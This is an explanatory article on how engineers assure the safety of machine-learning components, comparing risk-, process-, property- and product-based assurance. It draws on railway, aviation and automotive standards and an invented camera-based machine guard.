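# Risk-based, product-based, process-based and property-based assurance for machine-learning systems

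## Assurance and the four kinds of grounds for it

In safety engineering, assurance means grounds for justified confidence that a claim about a system is true. This definition comes from the international standard ISO/IEC 15026-1. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), a handbook from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, also uses it. The claim is usually that a system is acceptably safe, for example that a train's brakes will stop it in time or that a pump will not give a patient ten times the right dose. Engineers have long experience of supporting such claims for machinery and hand-written software. They have much less experience of doing so for machine learning, in which a computer derives its behaviour from examples, but manufacturers want to use it in cars, trains and aircraft.

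In the standard, "claim" has a stricter meaning than in everyday speech. It is a true-or-false statement that sets limits on the value of a clearly defined property, and on the uncertainty about that value, for a stated period and under stated conditions. "The brakes are safe" does not qualify. "In 999 applications out of 1,000, these brakes stop the train within 1,000 metres from 140 km/h on dry, level track, for the first five years of service" would qualify if the engineers added how sure they had to be of the figure.

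Assurance supports certification, in which a body examines the grounds and declares that a product meets the requirements that apply to it. A public authority certifies airliners. Car equipment is not certified separately, but new vehicle models must conform to national and international norms, and manufacturers voluntarily adopt further industrial standards. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) uses "certification" in a broad sense that does not require an outside authority. The white paper comes from a working group of DEEL, a French-Canadian research programme on dependable and explainable learning. The group includes members from the aircraft, railway and car industries.

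### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It is one type of assurance case, and engineers also write assurance cases about security or availability. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering give an example in an article for KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation. The top claim, that a product is safe, rests on the claim that the electrical hazard is under control. That claim rests on the claim that the power cable is undamaged, which in turn rests on the claim that the insulation is adequate. No further claim supports the last one, so it needs evidence, such as the record of an insulation test. Some steps hold only under assumptions, such as that the user has experience or that the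 current stays below a certain level, and the developers write these into the case as well.

The argument is the chain of reasons that joins the test record to the top claim, and if it is weak, even good evidence can fail to support the claim. The insulation test could be flawless and the product still dangerous because water gets into the plug. In *Software safety*, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) make the assurance of a claim depend on how well assured its premises are and how much reason those premises give to believe the conclusion. Safety arguments are rarely deductive, meaning that true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Most are inductive, so the conclusion follows only with some probability, and the judgement that this probability is high enough is always partly subjective. Writing the argument out at least lets a reviewer find where someone made that judgement.

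Many approvals have rested on less than a written case. *The role of certification in the safety demonstration of COTS EDDs*, a paper about off-the-shelf digital devices in nuclear power plants, describes a traditional approach in which engineers took compliance with accepted practice to imply adequate safety, and a later trend towards explicit claims supported by arguments and evidence. The traditional approach also contains an argument, that the device is safe because the supplier followed the standard, but nobody has to defend it step by step. SCSC wants a written case to record known deficiencies and the limits of its validity, and wants its owners to revise it as the system, its use or the available knowledge changes.

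### How a learned component differs from written software

A learned component is a part of a system, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. In supervised learning, engineers collect inputs, such as photographs, and label each with the correct answer, such as "person" or "no person". An algorithm then adjusts the numerical parameters of a mathematical function until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The engineers then fix the parameters and install the result. Delseny and colleagues consider only systems built this way. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for Britain's nuclear regulator, also deals mainly with systems that stop learning before deployment. If a system kept learning in service, someone would have to show that every possible change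 in its behaviour was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

Training does not deliver exactly the function that the engineers wanted. Call the wanted function *f*. It gives the right answer for every possible input, and nobody knows how to write it down. Delseny and colleagues distinguish three errors that separate *f* from the function that ends up in the product:

- The approximation error is the distance from *f* to *h\**, the closest function within the family that the engineers chose to search, for instance all networks of a certain design.
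- The estimation error, or generalisation error, is the distance from *h\** to *ĥ*, the best function obtainable from the training data, which are only a sample of the possible inputs.
- The optimisation error is the distance from *ĥ* to *h′*, the function at which the algorithm stopped. It may have settled on a solution that is merely better than its near neighbours.

If *d* stands for distance, the whole gap can be no larger than the sum of the three:

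*d*(*f*, *h′*) ≤ *d*(*f*, *h\**) + *d*(*h\**, *ĥ*) + *d*(*ĥ*, *h′*)

A richer family of functions can reduce the first term, more data can reduce the second, and a better search the third, but in practice some error always remains. Since *f* is unknown, the engineers cannot measure the gap directly. They can only compare the network's answers with the labels on a finite set of examples. Anyone who argues that a learned component is safe therefore has to accept that it will sometimes be wrong, and address how often and with what consequences.

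Conventional software also contains errors, but reviewers can look for them by tracing requirements to the code, which doesn't work for a neural network. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, emphasises tracing requirements from one level of detail to the next. In conventional code, a reviewer can find and read the lines that stop a machine when its door opens. The code that runs a neural network performs multiplications and additions, and much the same code would run a network that recognises cats. The two networks differ in a large table of numbers, and no line of code, and generally no single number, corresponds to a requirement.

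Often there is no complete requirement to trace. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, discuss a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. They also point out that a computer receives an image as pixel values, and that the concept of a pedestrian does not exist at that level. Developers cannot say in pixels what counts as a person, so they supply examples, and the training data largely serve as the specification. Adelard names the missing specification and the opaque decision-making as reasons that hazard analysis, the search for system states that can lead to harm, is difficult for AI. The same two features also limit what testing can achieve. In 2021, Delseny and colleagues found that the development standards then in use for aircraft, car and railway software did not cover data collection,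 labelling or training.

### Four inferences

Where the code cannot be read for its intent, confidence has to come from elsewhere. There are four main approaches, and each makes a different inference:

- Process-based assurance: the developers completed the prescribed activities, so the component is fit for its use.
- Property-based assurance: the component has every property on a stated list, and the list is sufficient for approval, so the component deserves approval.
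- Product-based assurance: the finished component performed well enough in tests or in use, so it will perform well enough in future.
- Risk-based assurance: the estimated risk of harm that remains after all safeguards is below an accepted level, so the system is acceptably safe.

The contrast between process and product comes from older software engineering. *On Software Certification* (Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford, 2010) explains it with a baby walker. Regulators publish tests for the walker itself, such as measuring the force needed to tip it over when it has run up against an obstacle, rather than asking how the manufacturer designs its walkers and reviews the designs. For pacemakers, whose software can kill, Wassyng and colleagues found that regulators relied on generic standards for the software process. They thought certification should focus on the product instead. Their view is one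 side of a long dispute about what a good process can prove.

In 2021, Delseny and colleagues distinguished process-based from property-based certification. In process-based certification, completing a predefined development assurance process is the assurance that the product complies with its requirements. Most standards in use at the time were of this type. In property-based certification, the assurance is the applicant's demonstration that the product meets a predefined set of properties. It is hard to prove that the chosen set covers all the certification objectives, and they saw no consensus on an acceptable set. Robustness, for example, includes in their usage the ability to perform the intended function when inputs are abnormal or unknown. Developers would demonstrate it during verification under a process-based scheme, while a property-based scheme could include it in the predefined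 set. They add that a framework can combine the two approaches.

Authors use these labels differently. Habli and colleagues use "product assurance" for confidence in the behaviour of the software itself, rather than in the rigour of the process. Their product argument for software that prevents an air-to-air missile from launching too early uses black-box testing, in which testers supply inputs and check outputs, and state machine analysis, a formal method that works on a mathematical model of the software. By the definitions above, the testing is product-based evidence and the state machine analysis is property-based. When Wassyng and colleagues call for a focus on the product, they mean an objective assessment of its measurable attributes.

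Delseny and colleagues' list of desirable properties also overlaps with process-based assurance. It includes auditability, the extent to which an independent examiner can inspect how the developers built and verified the system, which depends largely on the process. Their survey of railway practice also describes a risk-based route, though not under that name. European rules let a railway operator justify a change by compliance with a recognised code of practice, by comparison with a similar existing system, or by explicit analysis showing that the risk is low enough.

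Property-based and product-based assurance are the two kinds most easily confused, because in both the assessor examines the finished artefact. They differ in the form of the evidence. In a property-based argument, the assessor tries to establish a general statement about the component, for example that the network reports the person in every image obtained by brightening or darkening a particular photograph within certain limits. A product-based argument starts from a sample of measured behaviour, for example that the network reported the person in 995 of 1,000 test images. The general statement covers images that nobody has tried, but only within its limits and only if the reasoning behind it is correct. The sample can come from real operation, including in rain and with dirty lenses, but how far the result extends to other images depends on how well the sample represents them.

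Risk-based assurance is less self-contained than the other three. Estimating harm requires a figure for how often the component fails, which has to come from tests, analysis or trust in how the developers worked.

### An invented machine guard

The four inferences are easier to compare on a single case. Suppose a factory runs a machine that can injure anyone who enters the danger zone around it. A camera overlooks the zone, and a neural network trained on labelled images must detect any person who enters.

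A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. Here it would include the layout of the factory hall, the range of its lighting, the position of the camera, and the people who work there with their usual clothing and equipment. It would include a night shift under emergency lighting only if the factory has specified it.

Each entry into the danger zone is one demand, an occasion when the safety function has to act. A person who spends three seconds in the zone may appear in dozens of frames, but they all belong to the same demand. The factory allows the network to miss at most one entry in 10,000, a limit it derives from the harm a missed entry could do. The probability of failure on demand, *p*, is the chance that the network misses the person on a randomly chosen entry within the operating domain. The claim that needs assurance is that *p* ≤ 1/10,000.

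## Risk-based assurance, from possible harm to a permitted failure rate

The factory in the example lets its person detector miss at most one entry in 10,000, and risk-based assurance requires showing where that figure comes from. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which sets the method for assessing changes to railways in the EU, defines risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how bad it is, and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. A type of machine can therefore count as safe even though, with enough of them running for enough years, one will eventually hurt someone. The risk-based argument depends on a decision about what risk is acceptable and on a chain of estimates linking a wrong answer from the network to an injured person.

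### The steps

Engineers first describe the whole system's purpose, boundaries and operating environment. They then search for hazards, the states that can lead to harm. In the example, the hazard is that the machine keeps moving while a person is in the danger zone. The railway regulation requires a competent team to identify all "reasonably foreseeable" hazards and enter them in a hazard record, including those too minor to analyse further. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) identifies ISO 12100 as the key standard for machinery. It also discusses cases close to the example, such as AI that watches the safety zone of a circular saw. Some of these applications already run as assistance functions and could in future qualify as safety functions.

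For each hazard, the engineers then judge the severity of the possible harm and the exposure, meaning how often or for how long people are in a position to suffer it. They choose an acceptance criterion, a rule for how much risk is tolerable. If the criterion yields a rate, they can divide it among the parts of the system that could cause the harm. The learned component's share, converted into failures per demand or per hour, is its permitted failure rate.

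The component also needs a requirement in words. "Detect a person in the danger zone" leaves open how much of the person must be visible and how quickly the answer must arrive. Developers can address this by writing the requirement as a contract that guarantees a stated result from the network under stated assumptions, such as a clean lens and a minimum level of light. Other engineers must then ensure that the assumptions hold.

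Finally, the engineers use the component's measured or estimated failure rate to show that the residual risk, with all safeguards in place, meets the criterion. If the risk is still too high, they add safeguards and repeat the analysis.

### The machine guard's permitted miss rate

All the figures in this example are invented. Let *N* be the number of entries into the danger zone per machine per year, *p* the chance that the network misses an entry, and *h* the chance that a missed entry ends in injury. People often escape, because they are out of reach of the moving part or step back in time. The expected number of injuries per machine per year is

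*N* × *p* × *h*

Suppose that people enter 10 times a year and that 1 missed detection in 10 leads to an injury. The factory tolerates a rate *T* of 1 injury per 10,000 machine-years. The permitted miss rate is then

*p* ≤ *T* / (*N* × *h*) = (1/10,000) / (10 × 1/10) = 1/10,000

The two estimates happen to cancel out, so the miss rate equals the tolerated injury rate. With other estimates it would not:

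| Entries per year | Chance that a miss injures someone | Permitted miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 | certain | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | certain | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A tenfold error in exposure moves the limit by a factor of ten. If the engineers assumed 10 entries a year and people actually make 100, a network that misses exactly 1 entry in 10,000 will allow 1 injury per 1,000 machine-years, ten times the tolerated rate, even though the network is no worse than before. Whether its miss rate is acceptable depends on how often people enter the zone, and that can change after approval. Workers may enter more often once they have learned to trust the guard.

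The calculation also assigns the whole tolerated failure rate to the network, although cameras, cables and brakes fail too. If the factory reserved half of that rate for them, the network could miss only 1 entry in 20,000.

### Acceptance criteria

The example simply assumes a tolerated rate. In practice, engineers have to justify it, and they use several criteria for this:

- As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP): the people responsible must reduce the risk until a further reduction would take unreasonable effort.
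- At least as good as an existing system, often called GAMAB after the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*: a new technical system must be at least as safe, overall, as a comparable one already in use.
- Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM): a technical system must not add significantly to the risk of death that people already face.
- Positive risk balance: the new system must do less harm than the present arrangement, including the people in it. In ISO/TR 4804, a technical report on automated driving, this includes the expectation that automated vehicles cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers.

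ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") comes from British law. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says the courts have given little guidance on what the term means, and treats *Edwards v. The National Coal Board* as the key case. In that case, the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. It weighed the risk against the measures needed to remove it, and held that the greater the risk, the less the cost of those measures counts.

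Suppose a second camera for the machine guard costs 2,000 euros over its 20-year service life and would prevent every injury from a missed entry. Without it, one machine would cause 0.002 injuries in that time at the tolerated rate, so the camera costs 1 million euros per injury prevented. If the network missed 1 entry in 100, the same camera would cost 10,000 euros per injury prevented, and the factory would struggle to argue that the cost was unreasonable. ALARP lets a regulator set goals without prescribing measures, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* describes as an advantage. What is reasonable can also change as technology improves.

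Regulators do not normally use ALARP alone. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns sites with major accident hazards, refers to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations that divided risk into three regions. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, describes an unacceptable region, a broadly acceptable one, and a region between them where a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable even if the operator has done everything reasonable to reduce it.

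The other three criteria compare the system's risk with a reference. MEM uses a background death rate, which leads to very low permitted failure rates that a learned component may be unable to reach. GAMAB needs a comparable technical system, but developers often turn to machine learning because no earlier technology could do the job. A positive risk balance allows comparison with people, so its targets can be less demanding. The factory could apply GAMAB if it already had a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when someone breaks one. If a supervisor with a stop button had kept watch instead, a positive risk balance would fit better, provided that someone knew how often the supervisor missed a person.

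### Three routes in European railway law

European railway law combines several of these ideas in one procedure. It applies in full to significant changes. Novelty and complexity are among the criteria for significance, so a train that used a neural network to detect obstacles would probably qualify. The proposer, for example the railway company or manufacturer behind the change, can show that a risk is acceptable by one or more of three routes, and the independent assessment body may not dictate the choice:

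- Codes of practice: the proposer controls the hazard by following written rules that the railway sector widely recognises and that are relevant to the hazard. The risk then counts as acceptable without further analysis.
- A similar reference system: the proposer compares the change with a system that has proved acceptably safe in use and would still gain approval. It must have similar functions and interfaces and work in similar conditions. Where the new system deviates from it, the proposer has to show at least the same level of safety.
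- Explicit risk estimation: for hazards that the other two routes do not cover, the proposer estimates the risk in numbers, in words or both, and compares it with criteria based on European or national rules.

French railways used the comparison with a reference system, under the name GAME, before the European method existed. Delseny and colleagues apply it to autonomous trains, which would have to be at least as safe as today's trains before entering commercial service.

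For explicit estimation, a 2015 amendment added numerical targets for failures of technical systems. If a failure could lead directly to an accident that typically affects many people and causes multiple deaths, the proposer need not reduce the risk further once the failure rate is at most 10⁻⁹ per operating hour (about once in 114,000 years of continuous operation). For an accident that typically affects very few people and kills at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷ per operating hour. The EU's railway agency, ERA, still presents these targets in its *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment* to support mutual recognition, which allows a system accepted in one member state to be accepted in another.

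As well as meeting the rate, the proposer must control systematic faults through safety and quality processes drawn from recognised standards. The European Commission defines a systematic failure as one that occurs repeatedly under a particular combination of inputs or conditions. If a network misses kneeling people whenever the light is low, that failure is systematic. Even the most numerical of the routes therefore relies partly on process-based assurance when the component is learned.

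### Setting rigour and arguing residual risk

"Risk-based" also commonly refers to a practice in many standards, where engineers estimate the risk early in development and use it to set an integrity level, which fixes how rigorous development and checking must be. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 combines severity, exposure and controllability (how well the people involved could still avoid the harm) into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, with D for the greatest risk. Functions with no effect on safety need only ordinary quality management. In aviation, as Delseny and colleagues describe, engineers grade the loss of a function from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". They use this grade, together with any protection from the system's architecture, to assign a development assurance level from E to A, which determines the activities developers must carry out. The EU's AI Act also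 sorts systems by risk to decide which duties apply.

A high integrity level reflects how serious a failure would be, so it is not evidence that failures are rare. ISO 26262 sets no failure rates for software and instead recommends measures for each level, on the assumption that these leave a tolerable risk. For conventional software, engineers can at least point to long experience with the measures. For neural networks, as of 2021, they had neither the practical experience nor the empirical evidence to establish, for example, what share of a network's neurons the tests must activate before the network is safe enough for a given use.

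The machine guard needs both kinds of reasoning. The factory may demand a high integrity level because a missed entry could crush someone's hand, and the developers may do everything that level requires. They would still need separate evidence that the network misses at most 1 entry in 10,000.

### ISO 21448 and harm without a fault

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a broken chip or a mistake in the code. According to Delseny and colleagues, experts saw the need for a complementary approach during the standard's revision between 2016 and 2018, because equipment limitations could violate a safety goal without any failure in the vehicle. This led to ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) and misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee.

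Under ISO 21448, harm arises when a condition triggers a functional insufficiency. In the machine guard, the insufficiency might be that the network recognises kneeling people poorly because few of the training images show any. A technician triggers it by kneeling beside the machine to pick up a tool. The machine does not stop, even though the camera, cable and computer all work and the code performs every multiplication correctly. An analysis limited to broken parts and programming errors would miss this problem.

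Engineers who use the standard sort operating scenarios by whether they are safe and whether they are known in advance. They can address a known unsafe scenario by, for example, retraining the network with pictures of kneeling people or requiring technicians to switch off the machine before working beside it. They also look for unknown unsafe scenarios by studying which features of the surroundings could trigger an insufficiency. They repeat these steps until they judge the estimated residual risk acceptable.

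ISO 21448 requires a quantitative acceptance criterion for each hazard but lets engineers choose the value. Delseny and colleagues cite the standard's example of automatic emergency braking. Engineers use field data to estimate how often rear-end collisions happen without the system. The hazardous event must be less probable than that, and from this limit they can work out how many kilometres of driving data they need. The approach suits learned components because it allows for limits in their performance and requires engineers to find out how often those limits matter.

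### Two criteria for one AI component

Many proposed safety arguments for AI divide a top-level claim that the system is sufficiently safe into claims that the training data is sufficiently good and the model is sufficiently correct. Wolny and colleagues report that what counts as sufficient in one sub-claim depends on the others. Better data might compensate for a weaker model, so a reviewer cannot settle the sub-claims one at a time.

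Safety engineers have proposed a different structure for AI components that puts the acceptance criteria near the top of the case and has developers argue two of them separately. One is a fixed numerical target, derived for example from a positive risk balance, which they must meet with a stated statistical confidence. The other is that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A traffic-sign recogniser that misreads 1 stop sign in 200 may satisfy ALARP, but a car that relied on it would regularly fail to give way, so the fixed target is needed to rule it out. ALARP is needed because a fixed target gives developers no reason to improve a component that already meets it, even when a cheap improvement becomes available.

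The evidence for ALARP and for the numerical target comes from different stages of the work. Developers collect evidence for ALARP while they build and analyse the model. They monitor how much each measure improves the model and stop when further effort brings too little improvement. In a random search for better training settings, for instance, they continue as long as the model keeps improving to a reasonable extent. They cannot use these results to prove that the model meets the numerical target, because they have been fitting the model to the same data. They need a separate test on representative data that played no part in development. Specification and operation matter to both criteria. The specification sets the target and the conditions in which it applies, and during operation the developers have to notice when the actual conditions differ from those specified.

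The developers must do as much work as the more demanding criterion requires. If the makers of the machine guard reach 1 missed entry in 10,000 and could halve that rate with a few hundred more photographs, ALARP obliges them to do so. If they have tried everything reasonable and the network still misses 1 entry in 2,000, they may not use it as the only safeguard.

Both halves of the argument are open to criticism. Nobody can yet be sure that a developer has done everything reasonable, because too little is known about which measures work best for AI, and there is little experience with setting the numerical targets. The proposed response is to collect data in operation and correct the argument as they come in. That is sensible for later versions, but the first installation still has the weakest case.

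### Unlisted hazards, unknown probabilities and uneven risk

Risk analysis covers only the hazards that engineers list. They may never consider that someone could reach into the danger zone from above, outside the camera's view, or that a false alarm could stop the machine abruptly while a worker is steadying a heavy part. Wolny and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the law, finding no structured argument in the EU's Machinery Regulation or AI Act for why a product that meets the requirements is safe.

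Defenders of risk analysis can answer that the railway regulation covers reasonably foreseeable hazards, which a competent team can find, and that the team can add new hazards to the record when they emerge in operation. ISO 21448 goes further by including a search for unknown unsafe scenarios. For a learned component, random sampling also provides a partial statistical answer. If testers sample real entries at random, the measured miss rate includes misses whose cause nobody had thought of, but it excludes the arm from above if the test records only people whom the camera could see. A risk analysis can therefore support only the conclusion that the risk from the identified hazards is acceptable, and the case has to include a plan for finding others.

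Even for hazards on the list, many of the probabilities are guesses. Wolny and colleagues give the likelihood of safety-critical situations as a typical unknown, and suggest finding the steps of the safety case that depend on such assumptions and gathering field data about them. Some of the factory's figures are easy to check this way. A counter at the entrance would show within months whether people enter 10 or 100 times a year. But no one can run an experiment to measure the chance that a missed entry injures someone. The factory also cannot wait for injuries to check the result, because at the tolerated rate it would expect one injury in 100 years across 100 machines.

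Engineers can replace the guess with a pessimistic bound. Teaching material from the Open University explains that a risk estimate of one in a million is an upper bound, and that the actual risk is likely to be much lower and could be zero. If the factory assumes that every missed entry causes an injury, it no longer needs to know the true proportion, but the permitted miss rate falls to 1 in 100,000, which requires a network ten times better. If engineers cannot set even a bound, they can still judge the risk in words. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* applies the three regions of risk whether or not anyone can quantify the risk. Such a judgement can support a decision to stop, to add a safeguard or to go ahead, but it cannot produce a permitted failure rate.

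An average can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose that operators who walk upright make 9 of the 10 yearly entries, and the network never misses them. A maintenance technician makes the tenth while kneeling, and the network misses 1 in 1,000 such entries. The miss rate over all entries is 1 in 10,000, so the factory meets its target even though the technician bears all the risk. If the technician looks after 20 such machines, their chance of injury is about 1 in 500 each year.

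The usual remedy is a separate limit on the risk to any individual, which applies regardless of the average risk or the cost of safety measures. If the technician's risk must not exceed 1 in 10,000 a year, the network may miss at most 1 in 20,000 of the technician's entries. A criterion for the component can also require its remaining errors to be spread evenly across scenarios, so that good results for one group cannot offset bad results for another. Both remedies work only if someone counts the technician separately.

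Limits on individual risk can miss accidents that hurt many people at once, so engineers also limit societal risk, the risk to a group whose members may keep changing, such as the passengers in a rail tunnel. The Institution of Gas Engineers and Managers (IGEM) gives an example with 60 people present for 4 hours in 24, 10 present for 17 hours a week and 1 present all the time, which gives an expected 12 deaths. For an event of this size, it suggests a maximum of one occurrence in 1,000 years, regardless of who the victims would be. Neither kind of limit establishes whether the risk is distributed fairly. The technician may accept a higher risk for higher pay, while a visitor has no such choice, and the factory has to justify that difference on grounds other than the failure rate.

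## Process-based assurance and the machine-learning life cycle

In process-based assurance, the integrity level that engineers set determines which documents they write, which reviews they hold and which tests they run, with more of each as the possible harm grows. The aviation, industrial and car sectors have long agreed on most of this work for hand-written software, but they are still deciding what it should include for learned components.

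### From an integrity level to a list of tasks

DO-178C, the main standard for software in aircraft, states objectives and leaves developers some freedom in how to meet them. The level decides how many objectives apply and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition changes the outcome of its decision by itself |
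| B | Hazardous | 69 | Each decision takes every possible outcome |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement runs |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

Structural coverage measures how much of the code's structure the tests exercise. Suppose a programmer wrote a machine guard as ordinary code, with the rule "stop if the beam is broken or the door is open". One test with a broken beam and a closed door runs the stop command, which is enough for that statement at level C. Level B needs a second test, with the beam intact and the door closed, to cover the case where the rule doesn't stop the machine. Level A needs a third, with the beam intact and the door open, to show that an open door alone stops the machine.

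IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Its tables list techniques for specification, design and testing, and show how strongly the standard recommends each one at each level. ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles.

The reasoning behind all three standards is that software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic and begin with someone's mistake. Each activity is meant to prevent or find a particular kind of mistake. Tracing between requirements and code exposes requirements that nobody implemented and functions that nobody asked for. Reviews catch misunderstandings that a programmer would repeat when writing tests. Coverage reveals code that no test has run. Independence, which DO-178C requires for more objectives at higher levels, means that someone other than the author does the checking. Engineers also examine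 how the software responds to equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, according to *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* in Military & Aerospace Electronics.

This is a good reason to expect fewer mistakes, but it doesn't give a failure rate. IEC 61508 assigns a range of failure rates to each safety integrity level (SIL). At SIL 3, a safety function that has to act no more than once a year fails on between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 demands. Engineers can calculate how much random hardware faults contribute from data on the parts. For the software, they apply the techniques recommended for SIL 3, but no calculation shows that those techniques achieve the required range.

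### The "4+1" principles and where learned components strain them

The standards differ in vocabulary and detail, but Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, find the same few principles beneath them. The fifth is called "4+1" because it applies to each of the other four:

- Principle 1: safety requirements address the ways in which the software could contribute to hazards.
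- Principle 2: developers preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down into detail.
- Principle 3: the software satisfies the requirements.
- Principle 4: developers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software, including behaviour that the requirements did not anticipate.
- Principle 4+1: the confidence established in each of these matches the software's contribution to the system's risk.

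Infusion pumps illustrate the first principle. Some had a fault called "key bounce", in which the software read one keystroke as several, so a rate of 10 mL an hour could become 100. Hawkins and colleagues want requirements to name specific failures because a general requirement that the software be correct would not have drawn attention to this one. Developers of a learned component can easily name a failure, such as the network missing a person. But because the network will sometimes miss someone, the requirement must also specify a permitted miss rate and the conditions under which it applies, which a written rule for handling keystrokes does not need.

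The second principle was violated at Warsaw in 1993, when an Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain. Its designers had rightly required that the spoilers and thrust reversers work only on the ground. In the detailed design, the spoilers required either more than 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots, while the thrust reversers required the weight condition. The aircraft touched down banked to the right, with its weight on one side, and the wheel on the ground slid over the water without turning fast enough. The software met its requirements, but the aircraft ran off the runway and two of the 70 people on board died.

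A reviewer could at least have read the 12-ton condition and asked about a banked landing. With a learned component, the last step of the breakdown turns a requirement into a set of examples, so intent lost at that step shows up as missing pictures. If nobody photographs kneeling technicians, the component may ignore them, and a reviewer will find no written instruction to do so.

For the third principle, Hawkins and colleagues cite the Mars Polar Lander. Its engines probably shut down too early because of a software error, and the tests had not adequately simulated brief false signals from the touchdown sensors. Measuring structural coverage is one defence against inadequate tests, but it is of little use for neural networks. In *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025), Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company,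 explain that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test case can therefore achieve 100 per cent coverage, so coverage does not distinguish thorough tests from poor ones.

The fourth principle concerns side effects of design decisions. In 2005 a Boeing 777 from Perth gave its crew false warnings and its autopilot behaved dangerously. One accelerometer had failed four years earlier, and the software had switched to a backup. After a restart, the software no longer treated the first accelerometer as faulty, so it went back to the broken one when the backup failed. An analyst could have found this by checking what fault information the software kept after a restart. In machine learning, a training algorithm sets the parameters, so there may be no comparable design decision to examine. If nearly everyone in the training photographs wears an orange vest, the network may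 learn to respond to the vest. Nobody chose that behaviour, so no design document records it, and developers have to search for it in the trained network.

The last principle determines how much evidence is enough. The Boeing 777's primary flight computer has no further protection behind it, so its makers used triple redundancy and mathematical proofs. At the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a hard-wired system backs up the computerised one. Because the two are sufficiently independent, engineers need less confidence in the computerised system than they would if it stood alone. Both judgements depend on engineers knowing which extra activities raise confidence. Engineers know little about this for learned components, so aviation authorities have excluded the highest levels for now.

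### The W-shaped life cycle

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from system requirements through design to code, and the right arm runs up through tests that correspond to each stage on the left. Training does not fit anywhere on this drawing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software using machine learning, therefore inserted a second V for data and learning, which makes the whole a W. They published the idea in 2020, and Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps between the system requirements at one end and their verification at the other:

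1. Data management: the team collects, labels and processes data, and creates the training, validation and test sets according to the requirements.
2. Learning process management: it chooses the measures of performance, the candidate designs, the method for selecting among them, and the computers and software for training.
3. Model training: it trains candidates and compares them on the validation data until it has a best one.
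4. Learning process verification: it evaluates this single model on the test data and studies the failures.
5. Model implementation: it converts the model to run on the aircraft's hardware.
6. Inference model verification and integration: it checks speed, memory use and whether the performance has survived the conversion.
7. Independent data and learning verification: it confirms that the data meet the requirements and that everyone used them correctly throughout.

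The fourth step covers only one model because, as Cima and colleagues warn, evaluating several models on the test data can invalidate the guarantee about performance on new data unless the team controls this carefully. In an invented example, a team tests 20 candidate networks on the same 100 entries, and each network misses 1 entry in 100 on average. Any one network has a 37 per cent chance of a perfect score. If their errors are independent, at least one of the 20 will almost certainly achieve it, and the team will select a network that seems never to miss an entry. Similar networks tend to make the same errors, which weakens the effect but does not remove it. The test report would look the same whether the team had tried one network or 20, so only a record of how many it tried would reveal the problem.

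Good evidence can also lose its value during the conversion in the fifth step. Teams train the network on powerful computers and then adapt it to run on smaller ones, for example by storing its parameters with fewer digits. The network in the aircraft then differs slightly from the one that passed the test, and someone has to measure the difference.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, ties a similar life cycle to a safety case. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out six stages, each of which also contributes a part of the argument:

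| Stage | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements; the system and environment descriptions | Measurable requirements for the model's performance and robustness; evidence that they are valid |
| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data; a log and validation results |
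| 4. Learning | The model's requirements; development and internal test data | A trained model; a log of design decisions; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model and its requirements; verification data | Verification results; a justification of the data used |
| 6. Deployment | The verified model; the system's safety requirements and its environment | Evidence that the component still meets its requirements inside the system |

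Teams are meant to repeat this sequence. If a system fails verification, they may have to go back to change a requirement and collect more data.

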